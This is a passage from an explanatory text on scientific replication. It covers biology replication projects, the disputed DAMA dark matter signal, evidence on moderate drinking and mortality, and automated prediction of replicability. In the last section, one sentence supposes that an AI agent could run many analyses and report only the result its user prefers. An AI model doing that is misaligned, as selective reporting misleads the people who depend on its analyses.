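The committee rejected 53 of the 143 replications, or 37%, without knowing their results. Eighteen had strayed too far from the agreed procedure, nine had too few samples and six had inadequate records. Twelve used the wrong experimental unit. For example, a laboratory might split one cell culture into six dishes and count them as six experiments, although the dishes resemble each other more than six separately grown cultures would. The remaining eight had uninterpretable results or a combination of faults.

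These laboratories had volunteered, worked from reviewed procedures and could ask the coordinators for help. Even so, 95% of the replications departed from the procedure in some way. Cells grew differently than the original paper had described, suppliers delivered late, the COVID-19 pandemic closed laboratories for long periods, and researchers sometimes preferred another method.

The coordinators made mistakes of their own. In one procedure they copied a concentration as micromolar instead of millimolar, a thousandfold error. Two of the three laboratories noticed and corrected it, and the committee threw out the third laboratory's replication. After releasing their first results, the coordinators found errors in how they had compiled the data and revised the figures for 26 replications. They had already asked the laboratories that produced the figures to check them, but some laboratories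 had apparently confirmed them without looking closely.

Removing the invalid replications hardly changed the overall success rate, probably because mistakes can push a result either way. A botched procedure can hide a real effect, while counting six dishes as six experiments can make a chance difference look significant. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than the result of any one experiment, especially since only nine experiments had three valid replications. A laboratory that tests an AI system's proposal can make the same mistakes, and people may blame the proposal for them unless someone audits the work.

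Researchers' forecasts were the best predictor of success. Before the replications began, 70 researchers estimated the chance that each of 20 experiments would replicate. Their estimates were too optimistic overall, but had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the evidence that the replications later produced. Results from the MTT assay shrank less than those from the maze. Papers whose senior author published a lot did slightly worse, while the prestige of the journal or university made no clear difference. Surprisingly, results shrank more in maze experiments that reported more precautions against bias, though this finding rests on just 14 experiments. The team tested so many possible predictors that some of these weaker links are probably due to chance.

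### Single experiments and whole claims

One of *eLife*'s reviewers objected that the Brazilian project had taken single experiments out of context, so it could not settle uncertainties within any field or clear away false claims. The researchers agreed, but replied that they had set out to measure how often common kinds of experiment replicate, and for that a random sample works better than a set of important claims. They also thought that Brazilian scientists would more readily accept a less confrontational project.

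I find the reply convincing as a defence of the design, but it limits what anyone can conclude about the original papers. The coordinators took the first significant comparison they found in each paper, which often came from a preliminary experiment or tested a low dose of a drug. The paper's main conclusion can still be right if such a comparison fails to replicate.

The immunologist Bruno Lemaitre and his team spent six years working with other research groups to check claims about the immune system of *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, according to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*. They extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011, then looked for later studies that supported or contradicted each one. They also arranged new experiments for 45 claims that later studies had not addressed. Of the 1,006 claims, they classed 61% as verified,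 7% as challenged and 24% as never tested. The rest had partial or conflicting support.

This is a much better result than in the other two projects, but the question was also easier to answer favourably. A later study could verify a claim by a different method, even if an exact repeat of the original experiment would have failed. Such triangulation is often better evidence for the claim than an exact repeat. The literature is also biased, since scientists who fail to confirm a colleague's finding may never publish the failure. Two members of the team, including Lemaitre, whose own field this was, classified the claims, although other fly researchers could comment on them through a public website.

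In the new experiments, 38 of the 45 previously untested claims failed. The team had picked 31 of the 45 because they already looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It had picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and half of those failed. If half of the 240 claims that remain untested were also wrong, the share of false claims would rise from 7% to about 19%. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 14 easily tested claims, but the 7% is almost certainly too low.

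Sixteen percent of claims from laboratories at the world's top 50 universities were challenged, compared with 4% of those from unranked institutions. Prominent laboratories may take more risks or face more pressure to produce surprising results. Other scientists may also try to check their claims more often, which would explain some of the difference.

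## The disputed dark matter signal at Gran Sasso

Physicists on the DAMA experiment in Italy saw the same effect every year for more than two decades, but no other team has found it. In the cancer and Brazilian projects, by contrast, many experiments gave a positive result once, from a handful of samples, and then failed when other laboratories repeated them.

DAMA searched for dark matter, unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity and that makes up about 27% of the energy content of the universe. Nobody knows what it consists of. One candidate is the WIMP, or weakly interacting massive particle, which would usually pass through ordinary matter but occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. The DAMA team looked for these collisions using crystals of sodium iodide, which flash faintly when a particle deposits energy in them. The team kept the crystals at the Gran Sasso laboratory, where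 OPERA later timed its neutrinos. The 1,400 metres of rock above the laboratory stops most cosmic rays.

### The yearly rise and fall

Radioactive atoms in the crystals cause flashes too, and the DAMA team could not tell which flashes, if any, came from dark matter. It looked for a yearly pattern instead. If our galaxy sits in a halo of dark matter, the Sun carries the Earth through that halo at a steady speed. In early June the Earth's motion around the Sun adds most to this speed, so more particles should hit the crystals. In early December it subtracts most, so fewer should. The expected rate of flashes at time t is

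rate = constant + S × cos(2π(t − t₀) ÷ T)

where S is the size of the swing above and below the average, T is one year and t₀ is about 2 June. The constant includes the radioactive background.

According to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026), the first version of the experiment, DAMA/NaI, used about 100 kg of crystals, and its team reported a hint of the pattern in 1997. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, used about 250 kg and ran from 2003 to 2024.

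In *Dark Matter*, Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022) of the DAMA team combined 22 yearly cycles of data from both versions of the experiment. They looked at flashes with energies between 2 and 6 keV (thousand electronvolts). The rate of flashes rose and fell with a period of 0.998 years and peaked around 22 May, with an amplitude S of 10.1 counts per day per tonne of crystal per keV. In its later years, DAMA/LIBRA recorded roughly 600 to 700 flashes a day in this range. The daily count was about ten above average at the peak and about ten below average half a year later.

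This amplitude was 13.7 standard errors from zero, which physicists write as 13.7σ. The usual 5% threshold requires 1.96σ, and particle physicists normally want 5σ before announcing a discovery. Chance alone would produce a 13.7σ result about once in 10⁴² tries.

The details also fitted dark matter. The team found the pattern throughout its 25 crystals, but not at energies above 6 keV or in flashes that occurred in several crystals at once. A dark matter particle would almost never hit two crystals, while background radiation often does, so these multiple flashes served as a control.

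### Why other materials could not settle the question

Other physicists built detectors from xenon, germanium and argon. According to Martinez and colleagues, the xenon detectors are now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to standard WIMPs, and their results rule out these particles as the cause of DAMA's signal. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that one xenon detector has recorded an interaction that could be a WIMP, though the team needs more data to confirm this. Even if confirmed, the finding would not support DAMA's claim, because standard WIMPs that hit nuclei often enough to produce DAMA's pattern would have caused far more events in xenon.

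However, comparing results from different materials requires assumptions about the particle's mass, how strongly it interacts with each kind of nucleus, and how fast it moves through the halo. If a xenon detector finds nothing, one of these assumptions may be wrong rather than DAMA's claim, which is Duhem's problem again. Theorists proposed particles that would interact with sodium or iodine but hardly at all with xenon or germanium.

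Physicists could test some of these proposals separately. A Korean team used caesium iodide to check whether the particles were hitting iodine, and ruled this out for WIMPs heavier than about 20 protons. Experiments with detectors containing fluorine ruled out particles that respond to the spin of protons. DAMA's own upgrade lowered its energy threshold from 2 keV to 1 keV. The simplest WIMP theories predicted that the signal would either rise steeply or fall at the new energies, but it rose smoothly. The remaining theories needed careful adjustment to fit every result. Bernabei and colleagues still maintained that their signal was compatible with the other teams' null results in many scenarios.

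A matching signal in xenon would have been a form of triangulation, and better evidence for dark matter than one in a second sodium iodide detector. But when xenon detectors found no match, believers could attribute the failure to the difference in material, which they could not have done if a second sodium iodide detector had found no match.

### Growing the crystals again

A direct test therefore needed the same material, and few people could make it pure enough. DAMA had developed its crystals with a commercial supplier, using special methods to remove radioactive contamination. An early British experiment had 55 kg of sodium iodide but was hampered by unexplained flashes, which its team later traced to radon contamination on the crystal surfaces. Another group lowered 17 kg of crystals into the Antarctic ice, where the seasons are reversed, but its detector was too small and its background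 too high to test the claim.

The two experiments that eventually could test it used crystals from another company, which made the first of them in 2012. COSINE-100 began in South Korea in 2016 and ANAIS-112 in the Spanish Pyrenees in 2017. Their crystals still contained at least 20 times as much radioactive lead as DAMA's, and ANAIS-112 had about five times DAMA's background in the relevant range. Both teams had to compensate by collecting data for years. In a counting experiment like this, the standard error of the amplitude is roughly

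standard error = √(2 × background rate ÷ (exposure × width of the energy range))

where exposure is the mass of the crystals multiplied by the running time. Five times the background therefore requires five times the exposure for the same precision. After three years, the standard error for ANAIS-112 was 3.7 in the units used for DAMA's amplitude, so a signal of DAMA's size would have been less than three standard errors from zero. After six years it was 2.5, and such a signal would have stood out at about 4σ.

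### What the replications found

Carlin, Cho and colleagues analysed 6.4 years of data in *COSINE-100 full dataset challenges the annual modulation signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2025). Three of the eight crystals were too dim or too noisy to use, which left 61 kg of crystals. The team developed its methods without seeing how the count rate in the full dataset changed over time. Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues analysed six years of data from 112.5 kg of crystals at ANAIS-112 in *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (2025). The two teams then pooled their results in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (2025).

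The table gives the amplitudes in counts per day per tonne per keV, with their standard errors. All the fits assume a period of one year and a peak on 2 June.

| Experiment | Exposure (kg-years) | Amplitude, 1–6 keV | Amplitude, 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 (1–6 keV); 2,462 (2–6 keV) | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
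| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

ANAIS-112 alone excluded DAMA's amplitude at 4.0σ in the wider range and 3.5σ in the narrower one. The combined analysis excluded it at 4.68σ and 3.53σ. If DAMA's amplitude were correct, a combined result this low for 1–6 keV would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tries.

COSINE-100 alone provides weaker evidence against DAMA's signal. Its team excluded the signal at 3.57σ between 1 and 3 keV, where it is strongest. Between 2 and 6 keV, however, the team's estimate is about halfway between zero and DAMA's value and is compatible with both. Martinez and colleagues, who belong to the two replication teams, attribute this to a small upward fluctuation early in the data. The combined exclusion in that range therefore depends mostly on ANAIS-112.

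To check that they could have detected DAMA's signal, both teams added a signal of the same size to simulated data and recovered it without bias. Amaré and colleagues also asked whether changes in their detector's efficiency could have hidden a real signal. The efficiency would have had to vary by about 5% to hide one, but they measured a variation of around 0.3%.

When ANAIS-112 stopped taking data in January 2026, it had enough to test DAMA's amplitude at about 5σ. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review from November, still gives the six-year analysis as the experiment's result.

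### The same material, but perhaps not the same crystal

Even two sodium iodide detectors may respond differently. When a particle hits a nucleus, the recoiling nucleus produces much less light than an electron with the same energy would. For sodium nuclei, the DAMA team measured 30% as much light, while the ANAIS team measured 21% in its own crystals. A sodium nucleus recoiling with 10 keV would then register as 3 keV in DAMA but 2.1 keV in ANAIS-112, and DAMA's 2–6 keV range would correspond to roughly 1.3–4 keV in ANAIS-112.

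Both teams repeated their analyses with the ranges shifted to allow for this. Neither found a yearly pattern. ANAIS-112 excluded DAMA's signal at 4.2σ and COSINE-100 at about 3.2σ. The correction is incomplete because the lowest energies in DAMA's data would correspond to flashes too faint for ANAIS-112 to analyse. It also relies on DAMA's measurement from 1996, which used a different method from most of the recent ones. Nobody knows whether DAMA's crystals really are brighter or the 1996 measurement was wrong.

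### A yearly pattern made by subtraction

Some physicists suspected the analysis. The DAMA team divided the data into cycles of roughly a year, subtracted each cycle's average and looked for a pattern in what was left, rather than fitting a curve to the total count rate. In *Annual modulations from secular variations*, Buttazzo, Panci and colleagues (2020) pointed out that subtracting the averages this way is reliable only if the background is constant.

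Suppose the background rises slowly, from 1,000 counts per day per tonne per keV at the start of one September to 1,031 at the start of the next. Subtracting that year's average of about 1,016 leaves a remainder that climbs from −16 in September to +16 by the following August. The next year's average is higher, so subtracting it drops the remainder back to −16, and the climb starts again. The result is a sawtooth that repeats every year, even though nothing in the detector has a yearly cycle. The cosine that fits it best has an amplitude equal to the yearly rise divided by π, which is 31 ÷ π, or about 10. It peaks three-quarters of the way through the cycle, at the start of June. A steady rise of 3% a year would therefore imitate both the size and the timing of DAMA's signal.

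Buttazzo and colleagues simulated 13 such cycles with a rising background and no yearly pattern, and DAMA's method produced a yearly pattern at 12.7σ. When they instead subtracted a straight line fitted to all the data, the pattern disappeared. DAMA's published numbers fitted a cosine somewhat better than a sawtooth, but not by enough to rule out the sawtooth.

The weakness of this explanation is that radioactive backgrounds decay, and a falling background produces a peak in December. Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with real data in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*. They found no yearly pattern with their normal analysis, but DAMA's method produced one at about 7σ, with the opposite sign to DAMA's signal. They also simulated DAMA's detector with a background that decayed like their own, and got an amplitude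 of −9.8, which is almost exactly the size of DAMA's signal but again has the opposite sign. James, Rule and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion about the timing in *The DAMA/LIBRA signal*, and called the rising background that the explanation needs seemingly unphysical.

Bernabei and colleagues had made the same point in their reply to the critics. Each of their cycles began before the expected minimum in December and ended after the expected maximum in June, so a decaying background could only make a real signal look smaller. They also argued against a rising background, reporting that their results hardly changed when they allowed for a changing background. They added that a slow drift should have created a false pattern above 6 keV too, where they put any such effect below 1.5, compared with a signal of about 10. Electronic noise could in principle have increased only at the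 lowest energies, but they reported that it was stable and made up far less than 1% of the events they kept.

The reply rules out a decaying background as the explanation, and the critics accept this. Its case against a rising background is good, but outsiders can't check it because the DAMA team has not released its data. They can't repeat the team's analysis or see whether a different one gives the same result. A graph of the total count rate over time would show directly whether the background rose, and Buttazzo and colleagues said it would clarify the issue. The ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 teams have put their processed data online.

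### Significance and systematic error

A significance of 13.7σ compares the signal only with random error. It does not account for systematic error, which comes from the equipment, the surroundings or the analysis. Like the bias in the hormone studies, systematic error is not removed by collecting more data of the same kind. *First model independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2* (2018) reported a significance of 12.9σ, which rose to 13.7σ with two more yearly cycles of data. A fault that recurred every year would have raised the significance in much the same way.

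The statistical significance of DAMA's results rules out chance as the source of their pattern. The replications make dark matter a very unlikely source, because the halo should affect a crystal in Spain or Korea just as it affects one in Italy. That leaves something peculiar to DAMA's site, equipment or analysis, which nobody has identified. A seasonal change at the laboratory could act much like a confounder, and physicists have proposed temperature, radon, cosmic-ray particles and helium leaking into the light sensors. According to Martinez and colleagues, none of these is likely to produce a pattern of the right size at the right time every year.

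The SABRE collaboration plans to run two sodium iodide detectors, one at Gran Sasso and one in an Australian gold mine, which could narrow the possible explanations. If the pattern appeared only in Italy, the site would be the likely cause. If it appeared in neither place, DAMA's equipment or analysis would be suspect. Italy's nuclear physics institute, INFN, now has DAMA's original crystals, and Martinez and colleagues want physicists to measure the crystals' purity, light output and response to changes in the laboratory environment.

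## Whether moderate drinking lengthens life

DAMA's signal appeared in only one experiment, whereas research teams in many countries have repeatedly linked moderate drinking to a longer life, in studies that followed millions of people. Scientists still disagree about whether alcohol is the cause.

Epidemiologists call the relationship between alcohol intake and death rates a J-shaped curve. Light drinkers have the lowest death rate, people who drink nothing have a higher one, and heavy drinkers have a much higher one still. According to *Alcohol and the vasculature*, the American biologist Raymond Pearl observed in 1926 that moderate drinkers lived longer than both abstainers and heavy drinkers.

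### How the curve won acceptance

The modern dispute began in 1974, when Arthur Klatsky and colleagues reported that abstainers had the highest proportion of first heart attacks. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (Oppenheimer and Bayer, 2019) describes how this surprising result became a consensus. In 1981 Michael Marmot's team reported that, among British civil servants followed for ten years, moderate drinkers had the lowest death rate. The team considered whether the abstainers had already been ill at the start. If so, their death rate should have been highest in the first years and then fallen, but it did not follow that pattern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, though poverty or a slow illness can raise death rates for much longer than ten years.

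Short experiments showed that alcohol raises HDL cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. This suggested how moderate drinking might protect the heart. Eric Rimm and colleagues estimated from 42 such trials that 30 grams of alcohol a day, about two American drinks, would cut the risk of coronary heart disease by 24.7%. But HDL is a surrogate measure, used in place of the outcome that matters because it can be measured quickly, and several drugs that raise it have since failed to prevent heart attacks.

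### Sick abstainers and rich drinkers

In 1988 the British physician Gerald Shaper and colleagues argued that abstainers were a poor comparison group. Many were former drinkers, and they had more high blood pressure, diabetes and bronchitis than people who drank.

Suppose moderate drinking has no effect on anyone's health. A study includes 10,000 nondrinkers. Of these, 8,000 have never drunk, and 10% of them die within ten years. The other 2,000 quit because they were ill, and 20% of them die in the same period. In total, 1,200 of the nondrinkers die, or 12%. If 10% of the moderate drinkers die, their relative risk (their death rate divided by that of the comparison group) is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, so alcohol seems to prevent one death in six. This error is called abstainer bias, and the usual remedy is to compare drinkers only with people who have never drunk.

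That remedy does not remove confounding by wealth. Suppose that 6% of well-off people and 11% of everyone else die, whether or not they drink. If a fifth of lifelong abstainers are well-off, 10% of all lifelong abstainers die, as before. If half of moderate drinkers are well-off, only 8.5% of all moderate drinkers die.

| Biases present | Moderate drinkers who die | Comparison group who die | Relative risk |
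|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Former drinkers counted as abstainers | 10% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Drinkers richer than abstainers | 8.5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Both | 8.5% | 12% | 0.71 |

Researchers adjust for wealth by comparing people with similar incomes, but the adjustment is only as accurate as their measure of wealth. If a questionnaire puts a fifth of people in the wrong wealth group, the drinkers in each recorded group are still more likely than the abstainers to be well-off in reality. In this example, the adjusted relative risk would be about 0.89 even though alcohol has no effect.

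Drinkers and non-drinkers also differ in many ways besides wealth. *Alcohol consumption, physical activity, and chronic disease risk factors* discusses an American survey in which Timothy Naimi and colleagues compared the two groups on 30 factors linked to poor health. Non-drinkers did worse on 27 of them.

Other errors make moderate drinking look more dangerous than it is. *An Opinion Paper on the Cultural Heritage of Wine Consumption* (2026), which defends wine, points out that people often cut down when they first feel unwell, so a heavy drinker who does this before a diagnosis counts as a moderate drinker. Leaving out former drinkers can also bias the results. If drinking made some of them ill, their deaths should be counted with the drinkers', and removing them makes drinking look safer.

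### What happened to the benefit in 107 studies

In 2006 Kaye Fillmore, Tim Stockwell and colleagues sorted 54 studies by whether they had counted former or occasional drinkers as abstainers. Only seven had avoided both errors, and these showed no significant difference in mortality between drinkers and long-term abstainers.

Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, repeated the analysis with 107 studies of 4.8 million people, of whom 425,564 had died. Only 21 of the studies were free of both errors. "Low-volume" drinkers, who had between about one drink a week and 25 grams of alcohol a day, had a relative risk of death of 0.85 before adjustment. Adjusting for abstainer bias, age, sex and other features of the studies raised this to 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.01). Former drinkers had a relative risk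 of 1.26.

The paper concludes that low-volume drinking was not associated with protection against death. Its confidence interval supports a weaker conclusion, because it is compatible with anything from a 15% lower risk to a 1% higher one. The case against a benefit looks stronger when the comparison group is people who have less than one drink a week, which is too little to benefit the heart much. Compared with them, low-volume drinkers had a relative risk of 0.97, although that interval is also wide, from 0.85 to 1.11.

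The adjustment also has a weakness. Zhao and colleagues didn't have records for individual people, so they compared the results of studies whose designs differed in many ways at once. Across all levels of drinking, the studies without abstainer bias gave drinkers a higher average risk than the studies with both errors (1.19 against 0.98), as critics of the J-curve would predict. But the studies that adjusted for social status gave drinkers a lower risk than those that didn't (1.01 against 1.16). If wealth explained the drinkers' advantage, the studies that adjusted for status should have given the higher risk.

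Stockwell and colleagues (2024) then divided the same 107 studies by quality. In studies that recruited people fairly young and kept former and occasional drinkers out of the comparison group, low-volume drinkers had a relative risk of 0.98. In the other studies, it was 0.84. Defenders of the J-curve can reply that this result depends on which studies the critics classify as high quality.

Another approach is to leave abstainers out. *Risk thresholds for alcohol consumption* (2018) pooled data on 599,912 current drinkers from 83 studies. Their risk of stroke rose steadily with intake, while heart attacks were slightly more common at 35 grams of alcohol a week than at 100. This approach avoids abstainer bias but can't show whether a little alcohol is better than none.

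### Genes as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomisation uses genes to get around these problems. Chance determines which of two gene variants a child inherits from a parent, and later illness or income cannot change that variant. If a variant makes people drink less, researchers can compare carriers with non-carriers much as they would the two arms of a randomised trial.

The best variant for this purpose is common only in East Asia. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which an enzyme called ALDH2 then breaks down. People with the variant break acetaldehyde down slowly, so drinking makes them flush and feel ill. Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, used data from the China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of 512,715 adults. Men with two copies of the variant drank an average of 3 grams of alcohol a week,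 men with one copy drank 37 and men with none drank 157. A second variant, which speeds up the first step, had a smaller effect on how much men drank.

The researchers first analysed the men's own reports of their drinking and found the usual curve, in which men who drank about 100 grams of alcohol a week had fewer strokes and heart attacks than abstainers or heavier drinkers. They then sorted 161,498 participants into six groups by genes and region instead of reported drinking, and adjusted for region so that only genetic differences remained. The men's average intake ranged from 4 to 256 grams a week across the groups. In this analysis, the curve disappeared. For every extra 280 grams a week, the risk of a stroke caused by a blocked artery rose by 27%, and the risk of a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain rose by 58%. Light drinking showed no sign of protecting against either.

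The method assumes that the gene variants affect disease only through drinking. China was an unusually good place to check this, because a third of the men drank in most weeks but only 2% of the women did. If the variants affected strokes in some other way, they should have done so in women too, but they didn't.

Critics still question several of the assumptions. Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues (2026), in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, object that the method can't assess a whole pattern of drinking, such as wine with meals. The Chinese men mostly drank spirits. A genetic group that averages 100 grams a week can also include men who drink nothing and men who drink a lot, which isn't the same as everyone having a drink a day. The check on women could also miss an effect of the variants. They change how long alcohol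 and acetaldehyde stay in the body, so a given drink may do different damage in carriers, and this would hardly show up in people who don't drink.

Despite these objections, a large benefit for stroke still seems unlikely. But for heart attacks, the relative risk was 0.96 for every 280 grams of alcohol a week, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.18, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. European studies have to use variants with smaller effects on drinking and can be even less precise. *Alcohol consumption and its association with cancer, cardiovascular, liver and brain diseases*, a review of such research, includes a Danish estimate for stroke with an interval from 0.66 to 2.02.

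### The American trial that stopped

A randomised trial would keep both abstainers' illnesses and drinkers' wealth from biasing the comparison. Trials of hormone therapy had shown how badly observational studies could mislead, and by 2013 staff at the US alcohol research institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had concluded that only a trial could settle the question. They planned to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease, and to advise half of them to have one drink a day and the other half to abstain. The trial would follow them for about six years and cost $100 million.

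The institute couldn't pay for the trial alone, so it turned to the alcohol industry. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) puts the private contribution at $67.7 million, with $20 million from public funds. Recruitment began in February 2018. In March *The New York Times* reported that officials had courted the industry for the money, and in June the NIH ended the trial, with 105 people enrolled.

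An NIH investigation found that staff had discussed the science with the alcohol industry while planning the trial and had favoured the researcher who later led it. According to PBS (2018), the investigators doubted that the results would be "actionable or believable".

The design also had problems. The trial would have counted heart disease and diabetes, where supporters expected a benefit, but not cancer, where they expected harm. Two outside reviewers told the NIH that the trial shouldn't have gone ahead as designed, whoever paid for it.

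### The Spanish trial

A team at the University of Navarra is now running a larger trial, called UNATI, funded by the European Research Council. It aims to enrol more than 10,000 people in Spain, men aged 50 to 70 and women aged 55 to 75, who have between 3 and 40 drinks a week. Coaches encourage half of them to give up alcohol and advise the other half to keep to a "Mediterranean" pattern, with at most 14 drinks a week for men and 7 for women, preferably red wine with meals. Each person takes part for four years.

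Martínez-González and colleagues, who run the trial, had recruited 7,903 people by July 2025, about 2,000 of whom were still waiting for random assignment. The team planned to resume recruitment in January 2026. The grant ends in November 2028, but anyone who joined in 2026 will not complete four years until 2030.

The main outcome combines death with eight kinds of illness or injury, including cancer, heart disease, depression and dementia. The trial will test for non-inferiority, meaning that moderation passes if its results are not worse than those of abstinence by more than a set margin. People who ignore their instructions make a real difference harder to find in most trials, and in this one that would help moderation pass. If the abstainers keep drinking, the two groups will have similar results whatever alcohol does.

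The researchers know this and want a difference of at least 9 or 10 grams of alcohol a day between the groups. They also plan a second analysis that accounts for who followed the advice. But people who manage to give up alcohol probably differ from people who don't, so that analysis could bring back some of the confounding that random assignment removed.

### Two reviews for one set of guidelines

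While the trial was recruiting, the US government received two reviews of existing evidence to inform its new dietary guidelines. Congress had requested the first, the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025), which came out in December 2024. Its committee rejected studies that mixed former drinkers with people who had never drunk. In the eight studies it pooled, moderate drinkers had a relative risk of death of 0.84 (interval 0.81 to 0.87). The committee had moderate certainty in this association and in a 10% higher risk of breast cancer. It noted that high certainty was unlikely without a randomised trial.

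The second review, the Alcohol Intake and Health Study, appeared as a draft in January 2025. Its researchers added up the risks of the diseases and injuries that they judged alcohol to affect, for better or worse, because they thought that comparing deaths from all causes was the wrong method. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the final version put the chance of a premature death due to alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people who have one drink a day and 1 in 25 for those who have two.

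Both methods have weaknesses. Total deaths include many that are unrelated to alcohol, and if moderate drinkers have fewer of those because they are richer, moderate drinking will appear to have prevented them. The National Academies committee itself listed confounding as a concern. Adding up alcohol's effects on individual causes of death avoids that problem, but the result depends on which causes the researchers include, and the risk estimates for each disease still come largely from observational studies.

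The choice of studies mattered too. The Institute of Alcohol Studies, a British body concerned with the harm alcohol does, criticised the National Academies for considering only 23 articles on cancer when the other review had included several hundred. But the critics aren't all independent of one another. Naimi, for example, worked on both the second review and the meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues.

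The guidelines published in early 2026 recommend "less alcohol for better overall health" but set no numerical limit. The previous edition had limited men to two drinks a day and women to one. Ungar and Swenson (2026) report in *A government-commissioned study found drinking risks. US guidelines didn't feature its findings* that the second review's researchers published it independently in June, after objections from the alcohol industry and a congressional committee. Robert Vincent, the former official who led the work, accused the Trump administration of sidelining it, which the administration denies. An industry-supported group quoted by HealthDay had attributed the draft's conclusions to the "personal ideologies of a handful of researchers".

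### Why more of the same data won't settle it

Observational studies continue to appear. The American College of Cardiology's *The Health Impacts of Alcohol Depend on What You Drink* (2026) describes one that followed 340,924 British adults and compared types of drink as well as amounts. It used a questionnaire completed at enrollment, and its comparison group combined people who never drank with people who drank occasionally. People who choose wine over beer also tend to differ in income and diet, so comparing types of drink is confounded in a similar way.

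As with the pooled hormone studies, more data wouldn't remove the bias. In the example with the faulty wealth questionnaire, the true relative risk was 1.00 but the adjusted estimate was 0.89. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.97 with 10,000 people in each group, and from 0.88 to 0.89 with a million in each.

An AI system that read every study could find badly chosen comparison groups faster than the three people who coded the studies for Zhao and colleagues. But like them, it couldn't tell which abstainers used to drink if nobody had asked, or adjust for differences that nobody had recorded. It might be more useful for finding new natural experiments, whose weaknesses are unrelated to those of the questionnaires.

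A randomised trial would settle the matter if it counted deaths, lasted long enough for cancers to appear and maintained a large difference in drinking between the two groups. If moderate drinking lowered the death rate by 7%, as the adjusted estimate from the 107 studies suggests, the trial would need to record about 6,000 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 3% of participants died over four years, that would take about 200,000 people, twenty times as many as in the Spanish trial. It would cost about $2.6 billion at the American trial's planned spending per person.

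## Predicting and rerunning published studies by machine

A trial that settled the argument about moderate drinking would cost billions of dollars, and repeating a single cancer biology experiment cost about $53,000. If a computer program could read a published study and reliably predict whether it would replicate, people could skip many of these tests. DARPA started SCORE hoping to get such a program. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that the agency's Adam Russell imagined a kind of credit score for science.

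AI systems can also do part of the checking, by rerunning a study's analysis or trying a different one. They have become much better at this since 2024. But because an agent can run an analysis in minutes, it can also run fifty and report only the result its user likes best.

### People and machines as forecasters

SCORE collected human forecasts in two ways. In repliCATS, small groups estimated each claim's chance of replicating, discussed it and then estimated again. In Replication Markets, people traded on the outcomes, and the market price served as the forecast. The Center for Open Science reports that repliCATS was right 76% of the time and Replication Markets 78%, using the measure on which each did best. About half the claims replicated, so random guesses would have been right about half the time.

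These figures are probably a little too high. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes 38 ways of combining a group's judgments into one score, and when many methods are compared, the best one's lead is usually partly luck. Zimmer reports that the project checked the experts against 132 replications. With so few, chance could shift either figure by about seven percentage points. The experts still clearly did better than guessing.

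Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that three machine systems built for SCORE failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. One was a prediction market in which bots traded, and the others used features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. SCORE had few replication outcomes to learn from, so the developers built the systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems' scores did have roughly the same distribution as the experts' scores.

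### Three rounds of blind prediction

The Center for Open Science opened the problem to anyone with its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method and had to return, for each claim, a probability that it would replicate. In the first two rounds the claims came from SCORE, which had not yet published the outcomes, so the predictions were blind, as in CASP.

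The Center used the Brier score, on which lower is better. The baseline was 0.25, which a team that knew nothing about the claims could get by giving each one a probability of 0.5.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Replication rate, top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 percentage points apart |
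| 2 (early 2026) | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | 78% and 33% |
| 3 (2026) | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 61% and 29% |

The table uses each team's best set of forecasts, picked after the outcomes were known, which flatters the teams slightly.

The models improved modestly in round 2. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, the median model would give the higher score to the one that replicated 53% of the time in round 1 and 66% of the time in round 2, according to a preprint on those rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 63%, still well below the human forecasters' best results. The teams in round 2 could train on the outcomes of round 1, and both sets of claims came from the same project.

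Round 3 used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The teams could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones almost as well, but their probabilities were less accurate. The Center for Open Science suggests the teams had learned to expect a replication rate of about 55%, when the actual rate was 46%. This difference can't explain much of the decline by itself, because a forecaster who gave every claim a 55% chance would have scored 0.256 in round 3, just above the baseline, and several teams did considerably worse.

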